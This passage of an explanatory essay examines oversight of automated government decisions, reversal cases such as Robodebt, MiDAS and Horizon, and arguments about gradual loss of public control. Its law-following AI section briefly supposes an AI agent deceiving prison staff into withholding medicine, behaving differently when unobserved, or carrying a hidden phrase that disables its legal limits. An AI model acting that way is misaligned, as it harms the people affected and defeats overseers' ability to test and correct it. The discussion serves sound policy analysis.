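| Quick review of every draft | 50 | 10 | Very little |
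| Careful review of a random 100 | 50 | 4 | Roughly how often the machine is wrong |
| Blind second decisions on a random 100 | 100, plus time to settle disagreements | 4 | How often a person would have decided differently |
| Quick review with 20 planted errors | 51 | 10 | Roughly what share of errors reviewers catch |
| A 30-minute minimum for every draft | 500 | 40, if reviewers use the time | Very little |

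Carefully reviewing a random sample corrects fewer errors than spending the same 50 hours on a quick review of every draft, but it can reveal that errors have a common cause. If three of the four errors came from the same misread form, the office could fix the software and reopen every case that used the form. A sample of 100 gives only a rough error rate, because it could easily contain two wrong drafts or nine by chance. The office could also send the riskiest drafts for careful review. If the riskiest 100 contained half of all the errors, 50 hours would correct 20 of them, twice as many as the quick review. The Swedish screening trial was similar, in that only the scans the AI rated riskiest were read by two radiologists. The office would still need a random sample to find errors in drafts the software rated safe.

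In a blind second decision, the reviewer works from the original evidence and decides before she sees the machine's draft. The draft can't influence her, and she keeps practising the work. This takes a lot of labour because she does the whole job again, and when her decision differs from the machine's, someone else has to work out which is right.

An office can test its reviewers by planting errors in the machine's work. Airports already do this by inserting fake images of weapons into baggage scans. If a reviewer finds four of 20 planted errors, she is catching about 20%, so if she has also found ten real errors, there are probably about 50 in total. With so few planted errors, though, the true total could be anywhere from about 20 to 175. The planted errors must resemble real ones, unlike the time-loop alibi that Axon puts in police reports, and the office has to remove any that she misses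 before they reach the public.

Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. The same effect could make reviewers less careful as a machine improves, because they would see fewer errors.

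A minimum review time would prevent 1.2-second reviews, but it can't ensure that reviewers read the file. It works better as a limit on volume. At 30 minutes per draft, a reviewer with 1,600 working hours a year can approve at most 3,200 drafts, so an office that wants more decisions has to hire more reviewers. That cost is easiest to justify for decisions that nobody can undo. Shu and Wei would not let an AI system make such decisions on its own.

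These designs are based more on reasoning than on trials. Sánchez proposes that hospitals track how often doctors override AI and regularly test how they perform without it, but says researchers still need to find out whether this improves safety. An office with enough reviewers could run its own trial by randomly assigning them to different designs, planting the same errors in everyone's files and counting how many each group finds.

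## Why delegation is hard to reverse, and when it has been reversed

An office whose reviewers miss most of a machine's errors could also give the work back to people. San Francisco dropped its policy on lethal robots within about a week, and several American cities gave up predictive policing, but their police could manage without either. Returning work to people is much harder for an office that has relied on software for years.

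### Collingridge's dilemma and Arthur's lock-in

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. For example, a welfare office can easily cancel a pilot covering 200 claims, but the pilot may not include the unusual case that the software gets wrong. By the time the office has processed 200,000 claims, it will have seen that case many times, but every branch will be using the software.

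In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled buyers choosing between two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Chance events early on can lock the whole market into one technology, even if the other would have been better. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier version of the argument, describes an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once and drivers can choose either side of the road. Once enough drivers happen to keep left, everyone else has a strong reason to join them, and a small payment for keeping right would persuade nobody.

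In Arthur's model, two kinds of buyer prefer different systems. City offices, for example, might value system A at 10 points and system B at 8, while rural offices value A at 8 and B at 10. Each office already using a system makes it worth half a point more to the next buyer, because the supplier has fixed more faults. Once A leads by more than four offices, rural offices also get more value from A, so every later buyer chooses it. If A leads by 20, a rural office is 8 points better off with A, and a subsidy worth 5 points would not persuade it to choose B. Which system gets ahead may depend only on which offices have to replace their old equipment first.

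Economists disagree about how often this produces a bad result. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was little good evidence for the best-known example, the claim that the QWERTY keyboard had beaten a better layout. Arthur's model also describes many buyers choosing equipment, so it explains why offices end up with the same software better than it explains why one office can't return to human decisions.

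### What stops a working office from going back

The people who knew how to do the work may have left, and those who remain may be out of practice, although the evidence on deskilling is still limited. The supplier may charge for ending the contract early, or store the case records in a format that only its own software can read.

Other organisations' systems may also depend on the software. *Path Dependence* explains this kind of pressure using railways, where a track gauge is more valuable to a railway if more of the lines it connects to use the same one. If a payments agency and a tax office each expect a nightly file of decisions from the welfare office, officers who go back to deciding by hand still have to produce that file.

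Caseloads can grow to match the speed of an automated system. Before Australia's welfare agency automated its debt recovery, computers found about 300,000 possible discrepancies in people's reported income each year, and staff investigated about 20,000 of them. The automated system could send roughly 20,000 notices a week, enough to occupy staff for a year at the old pace.

Stopping can also call past decisions into question. If an office admits that its method was wrong, everyone it decided against may ask for their money back, and the number of those people grows for as long as the office keeps using the method. Refunds come out of the office's budget, so officials have a reason to keep defending the method, even though society loses nothing when wrongly taken money returns to its owners.

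### When going back is worth the cost

An office should take the work back when

*expected future harm avoided > cost of rebuilding + cost of transition*

Rebuilding means recruiting and training people. Transition includes ending the contract, changing the connected systems and running both methods for a while. If people cost more to employ than the software costs to run, the difference is subtracted from the left-hand side. Money already spent on the software doesn't count, because it can't be recovered either way.

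Suppose an office has 100 trained officers when it automates, and each year 15% of the remaining officers leave and are not replaced. After *t* years it has 100 × 0.85^*t* officers, or about 44 after five years and 20 after ten. Suppose also that officers would wrongly refuse 3,000 fewer people a year than the software does, and that each wrongful refusal does £2,000 of harm. Returning to officers would prevent £6 million of harm a year. If 100 officers cost £4 million a year more than the software, the net gain is £2 million a year, or £10 million over five years. The table assumes that the switch back costs £5 million and that each new officer costs £80,000 to recruit and train.

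| Years since automation | Trained officers left | Cost of rebuilding | Total cost of going back | Worth it for a £10 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | £0 | £5 million | Yes |
| 5 | 44 | £4.5 million | £9.5 million | Just |
| 10 | 20 | £6.4 million | £11.4 million | No |

The software makes as many mistakes in year ten as it did at the start, so going back has stopped being worthwhile only because officers have left. The real cost of going back would probably rise faster than this, because each remaining officer would have about one newcomer to train after five years and four after ten.

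*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) goes further, arguing that recovery becomes practically impossible once human capacity falls below a threshold. That threshold comes from a simulation of an imagined future with far more capable AI, so it isn't evidence about existing offices. In the staffing example, costs rise gradually, and the largest jump would come when the last trained officer left.

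The condition includes both the cost of new staff and the harm to people the office wrongly refuses, but the office pays only for the staff. It may therefore keep the software even in the first year, unless a court or a minister makes it pay for the harm.

### Robodebt

In July 2016 Australia's welfare agency began automating a debt recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported when claiming benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gave her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. People in her position had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years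 old.

Robodebt's calculation used fixed rules, and the lawyer Raymond Sun calls it "not technically an AI system" in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. An official with a calculator could have made the same mistake, but automation made it possible to repeat it 20,000 times a week.

Counts of the people affected differ because they measure different things. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said officials unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 526,000 people. The minister, Bill Shorten, said 433,000 people were identified in the Federal Court. About 381,000 people paid more than A$750 million in total, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*.

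Averaging did not comply with social security law, so every debt that relied on it alone was invalid. In early 2017 the government acknowledged that about one in five people who received a first letter turned out to owe nothing after they explained the discrepancy. Nobody knows how many of the others owed what the agency claimed, because it often did not establish what they had earned each fortnight.

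The problem with Robodebt was known while stopping it was still fairly easy, so Collingridge's dilemma doesn't explain why the scheme lasted so long. Government lawyers had advised before it began that averaging income didn't comply with the law. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government persisted until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The ombudsman investigated in 2017 but mainly recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients. Many tribunal decisions rejected averaging, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. But each decision settled only one person's debt, so the agency could accept it and go on averaging everyone else's income.

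The scheme also seemed to be making money. In September 2019 the agency reported that it had spent A$606 million and recovered A$785 million, a figure that included debts people didn't owe. The government had expected the scheme to save A$4.7 billion, but a royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, later estimated that it had saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, including the cost of winding it back.

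Lawsuits ended the practice. Victoria's legal aid service challenged the calculations in 2019, and in November the government agreed to court orders that averaging was unlawful. In May 2020 it promised to refund 470,000 debts. A class action settlement later that year covered 400,000 people and included A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. The royal commission then found that officials had colluded to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and the claimants went back to court. In June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That brought the government's total cost to more than A$2.4 billion.

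No payment can reverse the worst of the harm. The inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits in advance and checks later whether parents were entitled to them. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how, from 2013, the authority used a machine learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores, but the model's output didn't include the reasons for a high score.

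Formally, the model was at stage 1, and human policy caused much of the harm. If a parent couldn't account for part of her childcare costs, the authority demanded the whole benefit back. A mother who had received €12,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid €500 of her own share could owe all €12,000. The authority also picked out many families in other ways, such as by investigating the agencies that arranged their childcare, so the model wasn't the cause of every case.

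About 70,000 parents have asked the government to recognise them as victims, and it has accepted more than 40,000, who each receive at least €30,000. The expected cost of putting things right is well over €5 billion. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for the model.

Parents could appeal to human judges, but for years the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule. It changed its position in October 2019, after a lawyer, several journalists and two members of parliament had spent years exposing how the tax authority treated parents. In 2020 the data protection authority found that the use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had already stopped using the model by then. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021.

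Switching off the model was quick compared with repairing the harm. Officials have had to reconstruct files that are sometimes more than ten years old, and many parents have waited years for a decision on their compensation.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan introduced a computer system called MiDAS for unemployment benefits in October 2013, at a cost of about $47 million. When a claimant's records didn't match her employer's, the software sent her a questionnaire, often through an online account that she no longer checked. If she didn't reply in time, the software could issue a fraud finding without anyone looking at her case. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, so a $1,000 overpayment became a debt of $5,000 before interest. The state could collect the debt from her wages and tax refunds.

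MiDAS mainly applied fixed rules, and some of its findings came from spreading a person's earnings evenly over a period, as Robodebt did. These decisions were at stage 4, but many people missed the appeal deadline because they never saw the notice.

The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone and found that about 20,900 of them (93%) were wrong. Human involvement helped, but in further cases that staff had also handled, around half of the findings were still wrong.

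Claimants and a car workers' union sued in April 2015, and that summer Michigan stopped letting its MiDAS software decide fraud cases by itself. A 2017 settlement required the state to review past cases, and it refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court held that people could also claim damages for the violation of their rights, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million. But it kept using MiDAS for other work, so it reversed only one use of the system.

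### Britain's visa-sorting tool

From 2015, Britain's Home Office used software to sort visa applications into green, amber and red. The software appears to have relied on fixed rules, and one of them used a secret list of nationalities that the Home Office considered risky. Officials still decided every application, but they checked red ones much more closely. A 2017 inspection found that officials at one office approved about 96% of green applications and just under half of red ones.

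That gap doesn't prove the tool was biased, since riskier applications should fail more often. But the tool could reinforce its own ratings, as predictive policing software can, because refusals caused by the extra scrutiny became evidence for keeping a country on the list.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, took the ministry to court in June 2020. The ministry stopped using the tool on 7 August, before a hearing, without accepting that it had discriminated. The tool had sorted applications in a system that handles millions a year, but the ministry has not published an error rate or the number of people wrongly refused. Stopping was easy for the ministry because it paid no general compensation and does not seem to have reopened earlier refusals. Its officials had also kept making the decisions themselves, so they could continue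 without the tool's colour ratings.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its British branches. When Horizon recorded a shortfall, the Post Office held the person running the branch responsible. Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people of crimes such as theft and false accounting in cases involving Horizon evidence, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself. Horizon was ordinary software with no power to decide anything, but prosecutors treated its figures as proof.

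English law made those figures hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, partly because it was becoming impractical as computers spread. Courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A woman accused of taking £20,000 therefore had to point to a fault in Horizon, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs.

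Every conviction also gave the Post Office more to lose by admitting that Horizon was unreliable, because that would cast doubt on earlier cases. In 2019, after 555 people sued together, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could make money appear to be missing. Appeal judges quashed 39 convictions on a single day in April 2021. Appeals were still too slow for hundreds of ageing victims, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, a few months after a television drama made the case famous. Compensation has passed £1 billion.

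In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. One difficulty is that prosecutors use computer evidence in a huge number of cases, and few people want courts to examine the reliability of every text message. The ministry suggested treating evidence that software generates differently from material that a device merely records. In *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021), Paul Marshall and other specialists proposed that a party relying on a computer should first disclose its known faults and how its makers handled them. If this disclosure gave reason for doubt, the party would have to prove the evidence was reliable. Such a rule would apply well beyond the Post Office, for instance when a welfare office uses software to accuse someone of fraud.

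### What made these reversals possible

| Case | Software | Main period | People affected | Known error rate | What ended the practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed rules | 2016–2019 | About 526,000 | All debts based only on averages were invalid | A test case |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Machine learning chose cases to check | 2013–2020 | More than 40,000 recognised victims | None published | A change in case law, press and parliamentary pressure |
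| MiDAS | Mainly fixed rules | 2013–2015 | Tens of thousands | 93% of fully automatic fraud findings | A lawsuit |
| Visa sorting | Apparently fixed rules | 2015–2020 | Not known | None published | A lawsuit, before any hearing |
| Horizon prosecutions | Ordinary accounting software | 1999–2015 | More than 900 convicted | None published | Campaigning, a group lawsuit and a statute |

Litigation mattered in all five cases, partly because it made organisations pay for harm that had previously fallen on other people. It also let outsiders see documents that the organisations had kept private. But suing doesn't guarantee a reversal. Eric Loomis lost his challenge to the COMPAS risk score, and American courts went on using it.

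The victims also knew that something had happened to them. A person who gets a bill for money she never received has a reason to find a lawyer, and thousands of similar bills make a class action possible. But if software filters out a job applicant, she may know only that she didn't get an interview. Visa applicants never saw their colour rating, which helps explain why campaign groups brought that case.

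Small practices are faster to reverse, as in San Francisco, but large ones can be reversed too. A lawsuit ended Robodebt after it had reached half a million people. After a practice that large is reversed, however, refunds and reviews continue for years.

Having people who could still do the work mattered less than the staffing example might suggest, largely because of what the software was doing. A government that stops accusing people of owing money loses some revenue, but nobody goes hungry while it trains new investigators. If it had automated benefit payments, it couldn't stop paying them for a year while it rebuilt its staff. Similarly, the Post Office could stop prosecuting people in 2015, but its branches need an accounting system every day, and they were still using Horizon ten years later.

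These cases are a biased sample. They became famous because the harm was severe, the victims could show it and somebody eventually won. Systems that do subtler harm may still be running, and failed lawsuits get less attention. Most of the five also had a flaw that was easy to explain. A lawyer can quickly show a judge why dividing a year's income by 26 gives wrong results, but it is harder to show that a machine learning model is slightly too harsh on one group.

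Reversal may be more common, and less dramatic, than the famous cases suggest. *Automating Public Services* (2022), by Joanna Redden and colleagues, lists 61 automated government systems that agencies in several countries paused or cancelled. Agencies often stopped because they doubted that a system worked, as well as because of lawsuits, protests or press investigations. But the share of systems that agencies reverse is unknown, because nobody has a full list of the ones they kept.

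### Designs that keep exit possible

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. An expiry date is a simple way to follow this advice. The law or contract that authorises the software lapses after, say, three years unless someone renews it, so supporters have to make the case again using actual results. Utah set such a date for its agreement with the prescription company Doctronic. But renewal can become a formality. If all the trained staff have left by the third year, legislators will have to renew it regardless of the results, so an expiry date works only if the office can still do the work without the software.

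Keeping some people in practice is the most expensive safeguard but probably the most valuable. Suppose an experienced officer can train two newcomers a year, who can then train others at the same rate. An office with 20 officers left would have 60 after one year and more than 100 after two. With only four left, as in the staffing example after 20 years, it would pass 100 in three years. With none left, it would have nobody to train newcomers. A small core therefore preserves much of the ability to recover, provided its members decide real cases and don't just approve the software's drafts. Sahoo proposes protecting budgets for this capacity from short-term pressures.

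An office can test whether that capacity is real by rehearsing a shutdown. It switches the software off for a day, or for one region, and staff handle urgent cases by hand. Hospitals already practise working without their electronic records in case of a cyberattack. A rehearsal might reveal that nobody remembers how to calculate a payment, or that the payments agency rejects any file the software didn't produce. It could also show how many cases staff can handle, and so which ones they would have to put first. Rehearsals delay some decisions, and an office can make the test too easy by choosing a quiet day.

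Contracts can protect a buyer that negotiates before it depends on the supplier. The contract should give the buyer the right to its case records in a format other software can read, along with the rules, logs and reasons for past decisions, and should fix the price of the supplier's help during a handover. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services rights to move their data to another provider, and from January 2027 it bans charges for switching. But suppliers can withhold their trade secrets, so a buyer might recover every record and still be unable to work out how a model produced its scores.

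Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concentrated on making bad systems easier to detect. It recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms for experts to examine and give people a clear way to seek a review. It also recommended that a body have the power to audit automated decisions, and that important first-level tribunal rulings on social security be published. If such rulings had been public in 2017, lawyers could have seen that the agency kept losing on the same point.

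The government accepted 56 recommendations, fully or in principle, but on automated decisions it promised only to consider a new law and an audit agency, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such disasters. Carney had ruled against income averaging as a tribunal member in 2017, more than two years before the government stopped using it.

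## Whether many small delegations add up to a loss of public control

One agency ran Robodebt and another ran MiDAS, and outside courts could make them stop. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry about a society in which the courts, the economy and the rest of government also depend on AI, so nobody can step in. They think people could permanently lose control this way even if no AI system tries to seize power and each one does what its owner asks.

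### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately, for instance by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. According to Kulveit and colleagues, institutions also serve people because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants a productive workforce has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to give them political rights. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

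AI could weaken public control by doing the work people now do. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If machines replaced most workers, people would lose wages, and with them much of their influence as customers.

Governments could also come to need people less. Suppose taxes on people's wages and spending supply £80 of every £100 a government raises. A policy that puts a tenth of those people out of work costs the government £8. If taxes on AI companies' profits supply £90 and taxes on people only £10, the same policy costs it £1. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

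The government could protect people from economic losses, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on the government for their living while the government no longer depended on them for taxes. AI companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and became their closest companions, people might find it harder to organise against any of this. Firms, agencies and countries that held back would fall behind their competitors.

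In the milder outcome, people are richer and safer than today and still vote, but their votes change little. In the worst outcome, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

### What is evidence and what is conjecture

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Governments and economies have needed people's work, taxes and compliance | Well documented |
| They serve people partly because of this need | Historical evidence, which scholars dispute |
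| AI will replace people in most of this work | A forecast |
| Governments that need people less will serve them less | An analogy with oil states |
| Losses in the economy, culture and the state will reinforce one another | Separate examples, but no evidence of the whole cycle |
| The loss will be permanent | Conjecture |

The evidence from oil states is mixed. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a country with strong institutions may keep them after its government stops needing people's taxes.

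Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. Democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote, even though most no longer work or serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day. Nobody has seen what happens when almost everyone is in the pensioners' position.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues' own example of the tobacco industry illustrates his point. The industry spent decades using its money to influence laws and culture, but campaigners and regulators fought back, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022.

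Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that each remedy creates a new weakness, as when a basic income makes people dependent on the state. This is a reason to design remedies carefully, but it doesn't show that every remedy must fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself provoke major social conflict, which might speed up AI's spread, split it into different paths or reverse it.

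Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss of control has to explain what would prevent each of these. The difficulty of reversal can explain this for one office, but not for a whole society, since five large government practices ended despite such difficulty.

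### Officials who refuse

The argument is most worrying when applied to the state's power to coerce. A minister who wants to jail a journalist without legal grounds needs officers to arrest her, a clerk to process the papers and a judge to approve her detention, and any of them can refuse.

Officials have sometimes refused orders. In 1972 President Nixon's lawyer gave the head of the American tax service a list of hundreds of political opponents to investigate, and he locked it in a safe instead. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Commanders testified that he had ordered them to drag legislators out, which he denied. Many soldiers held back, and legislators voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later said the vote was possible because citizens had resisted and soldiers and police had carried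 out their orders half-heartedly.

Refusing to serve a ruler works only if the ruler can't easily find someone else. Norway's Supreme Court judges resigned together in December 1940 in protest against the German occupation, and the occupiers appointed others. AI could make willing substitutes much easier to find.

Suppose an unlawful plan needs 100 officials, each has a 3% chance of refusing or warning the public, and one official doing either is enough to stop it. The chance that all 100 cooperate is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If software does the work of 90 of them, the chance that the other ten cooperate is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%.

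Refusal is usually less powerful than this arithmetic suggests. In July 1942 a German police commander ordered his battalion to shoot about 1,500 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów, and offered to excuse older men who didn't feel up to it. According to Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted the offer straight away. That share is close to the 3% in the example, but the massacre went ahead because the commander didn't need every man. Refusal protected South Korea partly because so many people hesitated at once.

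Officials can also use their discretion against the law. After the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences. Software that issued a licence to every eligible couple would have protected those couples better. Replacing officials with an automated system prevents abuses as well as acts of conscience, and which effect matters more depends on who gives the orders.

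### Software that refuses unlawful orders

Developers might be able to build AI agents that refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should obey the people they work for only within the law. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their boss and avoid breaking the law only when getting caught would hurt him. Unlike AI agents, which nobody can jail, human officials also have to fear prison or a lawsuit.

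O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who will lose his sight without daily medicine. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, which permanently harms him. In the United States he could sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, he might have nobody to sue. The law he would rely on covers only a "person", the AI would have deceived the staff who withheld the medicine, and some states are immune from such lawsuits.

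In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest that Congress fund AI agents for policing, prosecution and prisons only if the government first proves that the agents follow the law. An agent that designs leaflets for national parks might not need such a test. Agents would have legal duties but no rights. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan don't recommend banning government AI agents, because a ban would give up better public services and leave officials without agents to help them supervise private companies' AI.

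Robodebt suggests that law-following agents could help, because one with access to the government lawyers' advice should have refused to send the debt notices. Such an agent would have helped Dutch parents less, because the courts upheld the harsh repayment rule for years and the agent would have followed it.

On the technical side, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone could know that an agent behaves as well unobserved as it does in tests, or that nobody has hidden a secret phrase in it that switches off its legal limits. A ruler who controls the supplier could also order a new version, and every copy may then comply, whereas he would have to persuade or replace human officials one at a time. But if outsiders could verify the model and stop him from changing it, every copy would refuse illegal orders, which no police force can guarantee of all its officers.

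*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that AI systems might cause harm even if they obey existing law perfectly, because some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, an officer who reads one protester's public posts learns a little about her, but an AI agent that reads everyone's posts every day could show the government who is likely to protest next, perhaps without breaking any law.

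### Expertise, decisions and human ties

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI will stop institutions from working, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions could work well without serving people. Hartzog and Silbey call AI a "death sentence" for universities, journalism, the rule of law and democracy.

They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as medicine, which people pass on by working together. They argue that AI damages these norms in three ways. When staff hand over skilled work to AI, they lose expertise and have less to teach their successors, while the software draws only on past knowledge. When software applies rules automatically, officials no longer ask whether a rule makes sense, and the people affected may never learn what the rule was. And when workers consult a chatbot instead of one another, they get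 less practice at handling disagreement and feel less committed to a common purpose.

Hartzog and Silbey also argue that an AI system can't show moral courage because it has nothing to lose. Their example of such courage is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer warning of American missiles was a false alarm. A machine may decline an instruction, but it doesn't risk a career by doing so, and that risk is part of why people listen to a whistleblower.

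The evidence for Hartzog and Silbey's claims is uneven. The colonoscopy studies leave it unclear whether people lose skills. Robodebt fits the claim about decisions better, since officials kept applying a rule that tribunals repeatedly rejected. But Robodebt also continued partly because officials, out of loyalty to the institution, hid its lack of a legal basis. Hartzog and Silbey present the destruction of institutions as inevitable wherever AI becomes widespread, which goes well beyond the evidence.

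Andrew Perlman, a law school dean, published a reply in January 2026, drafted with help from the chatbot Claude. According to Paul Horwitz's review of the debate in the law journal Jotwell, Perlman asks what AI is being "compared to" when critics say it is destroying institutions. For the tenant with the £800 deposit, the alternative to imperfect help from AI may be no help. Perlman would weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each use. Horwitz thinks this partly misses the point, because Hartzog and Silbey care about institutions as human communities and not only about what they produce. But he also notes that trust in institutions was falling long before AI, and he compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire.

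### Why control might survive

Voters, legislators and courts would still have formal authority over everything a government automates. They can repeal a law or cancel a contract, and public opposition made British ministers abandon their plan to hold some trials without juries. Kulveit and colleagues argue that politicians may still lose real authority by relying on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what they mean. But ministers have always relied on civil servants for much of this. Relying on AI would be worse if every adviser used the same model, and could be better if legislators could compare answers from several.

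Large bureaucracies already delegate enormous numbers of decisions without losing control of them. Dutch computers have issued traffic fines for more than 30 years, while parliament sets the rules and drivers can go to court. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, explains how American legislators supervise agencies without watching everything they do. They rely on "fire alarms", meaning complaints from people an agency has harmed, rather than "police patrols". This takes legislators little effort and often works, but people have to know they have been harmed, and somebody has to respond. Robodebt continued for about three years despite loud complaints.

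The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that there will be time to correct mistakes. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. New AI models may appear quickly, but organisations change slowly, especially where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and to spend more of their working time supervising AI.

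The evidence that adoption is slow is mixed. The AI Arbitrator and Utah's prescription pilot both started slowly, but Meta's AI moderation and Robodebt expanded fast. Adoption seems slow where it needs legal permission or the other party's consent, and fast where one organisation can decide alone. Even slow adoption protects public control only if someone notices the change, which is unlikely when authority shifts through habit.

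Better services could also give citizens more power. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan show in *Administrative Burden* (2018) how confusing forms and long waits keep people from benefits they are entitled to, and even from voting. A person who spends less time on paperwork has more time to organise or complain, and an AI assistant could help her find a flaw in a government decision. This seems the most hopeful objection, though it depends on who controls the assistant. If the office that refused her claim also supplies the assistant, it may help her with other tasks but not with an appeal.

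### Signs that would favour each side

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence with measures such as AI's share of the economy, the complexity of laws and the effectiveness of democratic procedures. Because the losses would be small, they could be hard to detect before people had given up authority. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns of this in armed forces and says that the concept still needs a formal definition. The table lists possible signs that outsiders could observe.

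| What to watch | Would support the fear of lost control | Would support the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Government revenue | AI profits replace taxes on people, and civil rights then weaken | Revenue shifts in the same way, but rights stay as strong |
| Court rulings against automated systems | Agencies pay the winners and carry on | Agencies change the system for everyone within months |
| New laws | Legislators can't explain bills without the AI that drafted them | Legislators amend AI drafts and can defend the changes |
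| Shutdown rehearsals | Fewer offices can manage without the software each year | Offices keep passing |
| Unlawful test instructions | Police software obeys, or its owner can secretly remove its limits | Software refuses, and independent testers can confirm it |
| Job losses from AI | Workers lose bargaining power, then legal protection | Workers win new protection |

How often people follow an AI system's advice is, by itself, a poor measure of whether they have lost control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes that deference isn't necessarily a problem, and that it matters whether deferring distorts people's picture of reality or leads them to judgements that aren't really their own.

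The signs involving revenue and jobs would test the most distinctive part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, that a loss in one area causes losses in others. Researchers could compare similar regions, some where AI replaces many workers and some where it doesn't, and check whether residents of the regions with more replacement later have less success getting laws passed or decisions overturned. They would need to start collecting data before the jobs disappear. Tests using unlawful instructions would produce results much sooner, because an independent body could send the instructions to a police force's software today and publish how often the software carried them out.
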